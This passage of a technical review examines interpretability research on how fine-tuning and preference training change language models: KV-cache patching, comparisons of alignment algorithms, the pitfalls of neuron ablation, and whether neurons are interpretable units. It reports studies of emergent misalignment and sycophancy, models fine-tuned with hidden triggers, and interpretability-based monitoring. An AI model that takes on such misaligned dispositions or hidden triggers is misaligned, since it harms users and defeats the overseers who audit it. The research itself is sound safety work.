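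The experiment also doesn't isolate preference training. The paper describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned but labels it "DPO" in a figure, and Meta reports using both methods to tune Llama 3.

### Copying the attention cache

A model's response to a prompt depends partly on what it computed while reading the prompt. At each attention layer, it stores a key vector and a value vector for every token. These vectors form the KV cache, which later tokens use to retrieve information. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied this cache between models to test whether fine-tuning changes how a model reads the prompt or how it writes the answer.

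The experiments used instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 12 narrow tasks. The training method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The original model then answered using the tuned model's cache, and the tuned model answered using the original model's cache. Each result is based on 860 to 3,000 answers.

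| What the model learned | Original model with the tuned model's cache | Tuned model with the original model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as answering in German or refusing every request | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions, such as giving harmful advice or being sycophantic | Often shows it | Mostly loses it |
| Skills, such as extracting data or transcribing Georgian pronunciation | Mostly lacks the skill | Mostly keeps it |

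However, only about 48% of Qwen2.5's answers were in lower case after the transfer, and performance on two skills got worse when the researchers also replaced the cache for the answer itself. For one of these skills, 17% to 41% of answers then broke down into repetition.

Loos and Eberle also replaced the cache gradually, token by token. Much of the change came from a few positions where the token was the same in every training example, including formatting tokens, words in the system prompt and the last token of the prompt. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can "write" a behaviour into positions that it encounters consistently. This experiment localises a behaviour to certain tokens, but the cache contains keys and values from every layer, so the result doesn't identify which layers or neurons produced them.

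The dispositions included emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. When the researchers left out the last token of the prompt, neither the cache nor the tuned weights alone were enough to produce misaligned answers.

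The comparison is useful because a harmful disposition and a trained refusal both seem to reach the answer through attention to the prompt. This fits evidence that attention brings safety signals to the end of a prompt before late neurons turn them into words. But the refusals that Loos and Eberle trained were unconditional, and the original models could already refuse, so learning which requests to refuse may depend on different changes. The reliance on the cache also weakened with higher learning rates and when the researchers trained all the weights, so it depends partly on the training method.

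### Six preference algorithms

Where training changes the network could also depend on the algorithm. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six algorithms in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, while DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO learn directly from labelled answers. The researchers applied each to instruct models with 3 or 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families, using versions of the same preference dataset.

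They then trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Probes usually worked best in the early-middle or middle-late layers. KTO and GRPO made the two kinds of answer easier to separate, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen. Wehner and Fritz similarly found that probes for toxicity became less accurate after DPO.

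These differences in probe accuracy mostly did not correspond to differences in answer quality. The researchers measured quality with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers are scored by another language model. In 16 of the 18 trained models, the score changed by less than 0.3 points. The other two were trained with ORPO, which cut Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. The internal changes that the researchers attribute to ORPO in these two models may therefore reflect training runs that damaged them rather than a general property of the algorithm.

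The study can't show whether different algorithms change different parts of the network, because the researchers allowed only the attention weights to change. Chen and colleagues instead trained only multipliers on MLP neurons, and their models became much safer. Developers therefore partly choose where the weights change. Sinha and colleagues also ran no ablation or patching, and they describe their results as evidence about representations, not causes. Their feature-level results are harder to assess because they report sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features but discuss a feature numbered 15,132.

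To compare the algorithms causally, researchers would need to run each algorithm from the same starting model on matched data, with all the weights free to change, and then copy attention and MLP weights separately. They would also need to match the models' behaviour. Otherwise, an algorithm that had only trained the model further could appear to use a different mechanism.

### The main directions of an update

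Weight changes can be concentrated even when they affect every layer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, examined the change to each weight matrix, ΔW, by splitting it into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + … 

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, b, and adds to one direction in its output, a. The part's strength is σ, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. LoRA limited each matrix to 64 parts. The researchers called the 16 strongest the head of the update and the other 48 the tail.

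Researchers used DPO to train two versions of one model on problems with checkable answers, using examples that favoured short, direct solutions for one version and working in several steps for the other. When they added only the 16 strongest parts of a version's training changes to the original model, most of the visible change in behaviour appeared. Adding the other 48 parts had little effect. A model that combined the strongest parts from one version with the weaker parts from the other behaved more like the version that supplied the strongest parts.

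Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strongest parts of the update contain what is distinctive about a training run, and are not merely the largest parts. The experiment doesn't rule out that size alone explains the result, because the strongest parts by definition make larger changes to the weights. Scaling up the weaker parts until both groups were equally large would make the comparison fairer.

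The updates were also less concentrated than a division into head and tail may suggest. The researchers measured concentration by effective rank, which would be 64 if all 64 parts were equally strong and 16 if only 16 were, with the rest at zero. In their main example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, effective rank fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in training and ended at 42.0. The same general pattern appeared in 12 settings that included DPO and GRPO, so it doesn't seem specific to one algorithm.

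The weaker directions mattered more during training. When the researchers restricted learning to the 16 strongest directions at every step, the model improved on some tasks but fell well short of normal training, especially on unfamiliar problems. A few directions can therefore dominate the final behaviour even when training only those directions is not enough to learn it. Each direction runs through an entire weight matrix, so an update with few directions can still affect every neuron in a layer.

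### Sparse updates

An update is sparse if most individual weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2025, including a paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning can change a small subset of a model's weights instead of the whole network. The changed weights can still be scattered over every layer, and a neuron has thousands of weights, so changing only a few in each neuron could affect all the neurons. A sparse update therefore does not by itself show that a few neurons are responsible for the behaviour.

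A 2026 paper by Adewuyi and colleagues, also cited in Zhang and colleagues' survey, suggests that training a random sparse subset of weights may be enough for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If many subsets work, the one that changed in a particular run is not the only place where the behaviour could be stored. Other work in the survey argues that an update's effect depends on its direction as well as its size and sparsity. Most of this research concerns reasoning tasks, so it may not apply to refusal or sycophancy.

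### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

According to an older account, a model acquires nearly all its abilities in pre-training, and fine-tuning is a thin wrapper that controls which of them it uses. This would explain why a little training can greatly change a model's manner and why behaviour that training suppressed is often easy to recover. Zhang and colleagues describe a continuing version of this debate, over whether preference tuning only makes existing abilities more or less likely to appear or also creates new patterns of reasoning.

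The cache experiments support the wrapper account for some behaviours. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning on conventions and dispositions acts like learned steering, which activates something the original model can already do. Ferrando and colleagues found that chat models reuse a base model's signal for unknown names, which is consistent with this. The account fits the skills in the cache experiments less well, because they depended on the tuned weights while the model was writing. The evidence on refusal is mixed. Some base models already refuse many harmful requests, but Du and colleagues found that the direction controlling refusal in an instruct model was largely new.

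A change can be "thin" because it adds few new abilities or because it affects only a small part of the network. DPO taught Yang and colleagues' models no obvious new skill, since a base model can already write harmless text, but it moved more than half of the MLP neurons away from toxicity. Sun and colleagues found that following a simple formatting instruction involved neurons in early and late layers and attention heads in middle layers. Evidence that training reuses existing abilities therefore doesn't show that a short list of neurons can explain the result.

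## What interventions on neurons prove, and how they mislead

Most claims about refusal or sycophancy neurons rest on an ablation. Researchers switch off a few neurons, see the behaviour change, and conclude that those neurons are its mechanism. To support that conclusion, they also need to show that the behaviour changed because the network lost what the neurons normally contribute, not because the intervention disturbed the network in some other way. They also need to show that their measurement captures the behaviour itself, and that other sets of neurons don't pass the same test just as well.

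### Disturbing the network

If a neuron's activation stays between 3 and 5 on ordinary text, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Later layers may then respond in ways they otherwise wouldn't. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, warn of this problem with zero ablation, and in their main tests they replaced activations with dataset averages. Amplification can push activations even further out of range, which may explain why doubling those of refusal neurons made one Qwen model repeat itself.

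Ablation also has side effects through normalisation. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its length. Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length 6, everything else adds up to a perpendicular vector of length 8, and only the second vector affects refusal. The total length is √(6² + 8²) = 10. Ablating the neuron reduces the length to 8, so the model divides the rest of the stream by 8 instead of 10, and the refusal gap grows by 25% even though the neuron's own output doesn't affect refusal. Ablating random neurons would rarely reveal this, because few neurons have such large outputs. A better control would ablate other neurons with equally large outputs.

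### Compensation by later layers

Later components can hide some or all of a neuron's effect. Suppose a neuron adds 3 units to the refusal gap. If an attention head that normally adds nothing starts adding 2 units when the neuron is ablated, the gap falls by only 1. If the head normally cancels the neuron's output, ablation changes nothing. Liu and colleagues suspect something like the second case in Gemma-2. Their layer-by-layer breakdown suggests that its earlier MLP neurons write a refusal signal, which attention cancels before the last layer. The null result in Gemma-2-9B therefore doesn't mean its neurons play no part in processing harmful requests.

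Liu and colleagues looked for compensation in two models by comparing the measured effect of an ablation with the effect predicted from the neurons' direct contributions. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that later layers made up for some of the loss, and a ratio above 1 means that they added to it.

| Measured effect / predicted effect | 50 neurons | 200 neurons | 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
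| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

The prediction is nearly right for Qwen3-4B. In Llama-3.2-3B, later layers apparently relied on the output of the ablated neurons, so removing those neurons had further effects. Neither model shows much net compensation on average, though there could be some on particular prompts.

### Which word counts as the behaviour

A measure based on an answer's first word can misrepresent the whole answer, as the refusal results in Qwen3-4B showed, and the neurons it identifies depend on the chosen word. Liu and colleagues ablated neurons selected for each of the first four tokens of a refusal. The table gives their full results as the number of answers, out of 16, that they counted as compliance.

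| Neurons ablated | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| For "I" | 0 | 6 |
| For "can" | 0 | 1 |
| For "'t" | 14 | 1 |
| For "provide" | 0 | 0 |
| All four sets | 1 | 15 |

The combined set had a larger effect in Qwen than the four separate sets added together, but in Llama its effect was far smaller than that of one of its parts. Sets with no neurons in common can still affect each other's results, so the small overlap between these sets is not enough to show that each position has an independent circuit, as Liu and colleagues infer it does.

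Simple cancellation could explain the Llama result, although it looks like a strong interaction. Suppose the refusal gap is +4. Ablating the neurons for "'t" lowers it by 6, to −2, so the model complies. Ablating the neurons for "I" raises it by 3, to +7, so the model still refuses and the count stays at zero. Ablating both leaves +1, and the model refuses, even though the effects add exactly. Alternatively, ablating the neurons for "I" may make the model open with a different word and never reach "can't", where the other neurons would have mattered. The appendix gives only the counts. Measuring the gap for every set and publishing the model's answers would show which explanation is right.

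### Do the effects of neurons add up?

A ranked list of neurons is easy to interpret only if each neuron's effect is roughly the same whatever else researchers ablate. Liu and colleagues tested this on pairs. If E is the change in the gap after an ablation, then

violation = |E(both) − E(first) − E(second)| / |E(both)|

If ablating two neurons separately lowers the gap by 0.5 and 0.4, and ablating both lowers it by 1.2, the violation of additivity is (1.2 − 0.9) / 1.2, or 0.25. The researchers measured all 105 pairs among the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models.

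| | Average effect of one neuron | Violation, same layer | Violation, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

The last two rows are not evidence for or against interaction, because dividing by effects smaller than the measurement noise gives large, meaningless results. The test therefore can't show whether the sycophancy neurons in Qwen3.5-2B act together.

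In Qwen3-4B, the effects are close to additive, but that row includes only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5, which leaves out the noisiest cases. The Llama row has no such filter, so noise may have inflated its cross-layer figure of 0.26. Noise is unlikely to explain that whole figure, since the same-layer figure is only a quarter as large.

The effects of neurons in the same layer need not add exactly, because later layers can still respond to two outputs together differently from the sum of their responses to each. Liu and colleagues say the effects must add exactly because the neurons compute their activations from the same input, but that reasoning holds only for the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the 15 neurons are in the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits remain, so low violations of additivity are expected among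 those seven. Neurons in different layers have more opportunity to interact, and the researchers attribute the Llama result to attention linking one MLP layer to the next.

Small violations between pairs can also add up to a large one across a whole set. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. If each neuron lowers the gap by 0.5 and each pair interacts by 0.02, the separate effects total 25, and the interactions add another 24.5 if they all also lower the gap. The interactions evidently don't add up this way in Qwen3-4B, because the measured effect of ablating all 50 neurons was close to the prediction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the prediction fell short by more as the set grew, but interactions between pairs didn't explain the shortfall, since their correlation with it across prompts was only 0.20.

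The direction of an effect can vary as well as its size. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, switched off one attention head or MLP layer at a time and measured whether the model's preference for a target behaviour rose or fell. They don't assume that the effects of separate components add up. On the same input, some components raised the preference while others lowered it, and some raised it on one input but lowered it on another. Averaging over prompts could give such a component a score near zero even though it strongly affects each one. DPO weakened many of the opposing effects without always removing them, so a model can behave as intended while some of its components still lower its preference for that behaviour.

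### Different rankings find different neurons

The neurons a study reports also depend on how it ranks them. Liu and colleagues compared perturbation probing with three gradient-based methods. A gradient measures how much the refusal gap would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. The first method ranks neurons by the gradient alone. The second multiplies the gradient by the activation, which estimates how much of the gap ablating the neuron would remove. The third, integrated gradients, averages the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, because the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

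The table shows how ablating the highest-ranked neurons changed the refusal gap. The gradient columns give the best result of the three methods.

| | Perturbation, 10 neurons | Best gradient, 10 neurons | Perturbation, 50 neurons | Best gradient, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +4.5% | −2.1% | −29.2% | −31.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | −56.2% | −40.7% | −61.2% | −51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −26.4% | −31.5% | −56.9% | −63.0% |
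| Qwen2.5-14B | −50.7% | −48.5% | −58.0% | −64.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.6% | −18.7% | −33.7% | −49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.7% | −25.2% | −30.2% | −43.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbation probing works better on Qwen models and gradient methods work better on Llama. Gradient methods did work better on both Llama models. But with 50 neurons, perturbation probing came first in only one of the four Qwen models, Qwen3-4B, on which most of the paper's claims rest. Counting the best of three gradient methods gives gradients an advantage, but integrated gradients alone still beat perturbation probing in five of the six models, though by less than a point in Qwen3.5-2B.

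The likely reason for the Llama result is that a gradient includes a neuron's indirect effects through later layers, while perturbation probing measures only its direct contribution along the gap's direction. Indirect effects seem to matter more in Llama, where cross-layer violations were larger and ablation had a larger effect than the direct contributions predicted.

A method can produce a larger fall in the gap without finding the neurons that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The gradient is specific to the refusal gap, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they describe gradient methods as finding neurons that are important for any task. But these methods don't compare harmful prompts with altered ones, so they will also select neurons like C in the three-neuron example, which supports refusal on every prompt. To compare the methods on what matters for refusal, researchers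 could copy the activations of each method's neurons from harmful prompts into harmless ones, because that test excludes neurons like C.

### Rival sets of neurons

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

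Ranking neurons carries the same risk. If the contributions of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons to the refusal gap were random numbers from a single bell curve, the 50 largest would add up to about 27 times the typical total for 50 neurons chosen at random. Ablating them would have a much larger effect than ablating 50 random neurons, even though none of them had a special role. If each neuron's contribution were the same on every prompt, the result would also hold on new prompts.

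Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a set of refusal neurons, these comparisons would each test a different alternative:

| Neurons ablated for comparison | Alternative explanation tested |
|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layers | Any neurons in those layers would have this effect |
| Neurons with equally large outputs | The ablation disturbs the network in general |
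| Neurons selected by the same score on an unrelated contrast | The score always finds neurons that move the gap |
| The best set that excludes the original neurons | Other neurons would do just as well |

Most of the experiments on preference-trained models include only the first comparison, and some include none.

Even with all four, the data may not identify a single set of neurons. Suppose a model's refusal gap is −5 without neurons A, B and C, and each of them adds 3. With all three active, the gap is +4 and the model refuses. Removing any two lowers the gap to −2, which ends the refusal. Activating any two when all three are off raises it to +1, which restores the refusal. All three pairs therefore pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. In a larger network, if any 50 of 100 equal neurons were enough, there would be about 10²⁹ equivalent sets of 50.

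Researchers have found signs of this in real models. Different selections of weights made instruct models refuse, and separate subsets of the neurons Yavuz studied changed the same answer. Méloux and colleagues think this problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, is one reason findings in the field vary so much and often fail to generalise.

Measuring how much of the behaviour a set accounts for is more informative than counting changed answers. Arora and colleagues use two such measures, which earlier work on circuits had introduced. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is active:

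faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with nothing) / (normal gap − gap with nothing)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else active. A perfect circuit scores 100% on faithfulness and 0% on completeness. In the example, each pair has a faithfulness of (1 + 5) / (4 + 5), or 67%, and a completeness of (−2 + 5) / (4 + 5), or 33%. Only the full set of three neurons scores 100% and 0%. The two measures show that each pair is only part of the mechanism, which the refusals alone did not show. Liu and colleagues left the rest of the network running when they copied their 50 neurons' activations, so they did not measure faithfulness in this sense.

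### Control without the mechanism

An intervention can change a model's behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose neuron D has an activation of 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but affects nothing. Neuron E has an activation of 0 on both, but would produce a refusal if active. Researchers look for a direction that controls refusal and choose the one halfway between D and E. A harmful prompt and a harmless one differ by 4 along D, and therefore by 4/√2 along this diagonal. Shifting the harmless prompt's activations by that amount along the diagonal raises both D and E by 2. E is now active, so the model refuses. The researchers have copied a real difference between the prompts and changed the behaviour, yet in normal use neither neuron passes information about harm to the output.

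Makelov and colleagues (2024) described this illusion, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite their work to distinguish manipulating a behaviour from correctly attributing it. Copying the activations of whole neurons avoids the illusion. D would change to 4, E would stay at 0 and the model would still answer the harmless request. Neurons have this advantage over arbitrary directions, but copying only some of a network's neurons can still create combinations of activity that never occur naturally.

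Zhang, Guo and colleagues froze a model's weights and trained small controllers that adjust the output of a few components. With between 256 and 16,384 trainable parameters, the controllers produced results competitive with DPO on three tasks: answering from a supplied text that contradicted what the model had learned, writing film reviews with a chosen sentiment, and summarising. The comparison used published DPO models and did not match the amount of data or computing power. Still, it shows that two very different changes can lead to similar behaviour, so the success of one is little evidence of how the other works.

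Finding where a behaviour occurs may not show where to edit it either. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that knowing which layers recovered a fact when their activity was restored barely helped predict which layers were best for changing that fact. Editing a layer can work because later layers depend on its output, even if the information came from elsewhere.

Another problem is that training can change which neurons matter. Some methods first locate the neurons responsible for a task and then fine-tune only those. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that this fails when the task is new to the model. The neurons that will eventually perform the task don't yet do so, and freezing them makes the task harder to learn. To predict which neurons will matter later, they train the model briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, measure how each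 neuron's estimated effect starts to change, and extrapolate that change to the end of training. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning worked better with neurons chosen this way than with neurons chosen by existing methods.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how far preference training moves a mechanism to different neurons. But they are a reason not to assume that the neurons behind a base model's occasional refusals are the right ones to train.

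### Is the neuron the right unit?

All these tests depend on individual neurons being sensible things to ablate. For several years, many researchers thought they weren't. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons. If that is right, ablating one neuron damages several concepts, and each of those concepts survives in many other neurons.

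Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate the concepts again, but they reconstruct the original activity imperfectly. Researchers have to add back an error term that they can't interpret and that may contain part of the behaviour they want to explain. The autoencoders can also split one concept across several features, or learn a feature that absorbs part of another concept.

Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be more complicated than circuits made of learned features. They studied how the base model Llama 3.1 8B makes a simple grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "The parents". They used 300 pairs of sentences to select components and 40 other pairs to evaluate them. Earlier comparisons had mostly treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as its neurons. Using the hidden units instead, as the experiments on refusal and toxicity did,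 made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Integrated gradients still gave somewhat larger circuits for neurons than for learned features. The researchers then used RelP, which treats each non-linear part of the network as a fixed multiplier for a given input. This makes the network linear when assigning credit, but the final tests still use the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the difference from learned features disappeared.

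The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two components. The task is a choice between two verb forms in a base model, so the result doesn't show that refusal or sycophancy has an equally small circuit. It does show that the ranking method can make neurons look less suitable than they are. RelP might find smaller sets than perturbation probing or integrated gradients, but Liu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

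Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find an image model's car and dog neurons, which became a standard example. He now thinks the car concept was not hidden among the dog neurons, because no later neuron reads that combination back out. In his account, a neuron that seems to have unrelated roles has usually extended one role to related cases. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

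Each neuron has two "poles", its positive and negative activations. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one role.

Separating positive from negative activations matters for the refusal experiments because more than half of the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B support refusal through negative activations, which reverse the effect of their value vectors. Chen and colleagues described the safety neurons in Llama 2 by the words their value vectors promote, such as "sugar" and "flesh". Some of those descriptions could be backwards, because neurons with mostly negative activations when the model responds to a harmful request would suppress those words.

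Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also defend neurons, by looking at what each one adds to the residual stream, not just what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had made the case against neurons three years earlier.

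A behaviour can depend on many neurons even when each one is interpretable. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Toxicity may be similar. Each neuron that DPO moved might have a clear role, but a full explanation would still involve more than half of the network.

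Evidence on how many neurons a model needs supports the same conclusion. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one test, keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of a Qwen model in use for each token raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. In a model with 1.3 million MLP neurons, 21.5% is about 280,000 neurons for every token. That is closer to the number someone would have to consider to explain everything the model does at that token than to the size of a refusal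 circuit, because many of those neurons will be irrelevant to any one behaviour.

Neurons may be more useful for comparing a model before and after training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied several models deliberately fine-tuned to have flaws such as hidden triggers and emergent misalignment, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pre-training, and that examining neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Applying the same comparison to models before and after DPO would test whether preference training also reuses existing functions.

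The laboratories that have worked longest on complete explanations have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

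Monitoring a model requires weaker evidence than repairing it. A neuron like B in the three-neuron example, which responds to harmful prompts but has no effect on refusal, would still work as a warning signal even though altering it wouldn't change the behaviour. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
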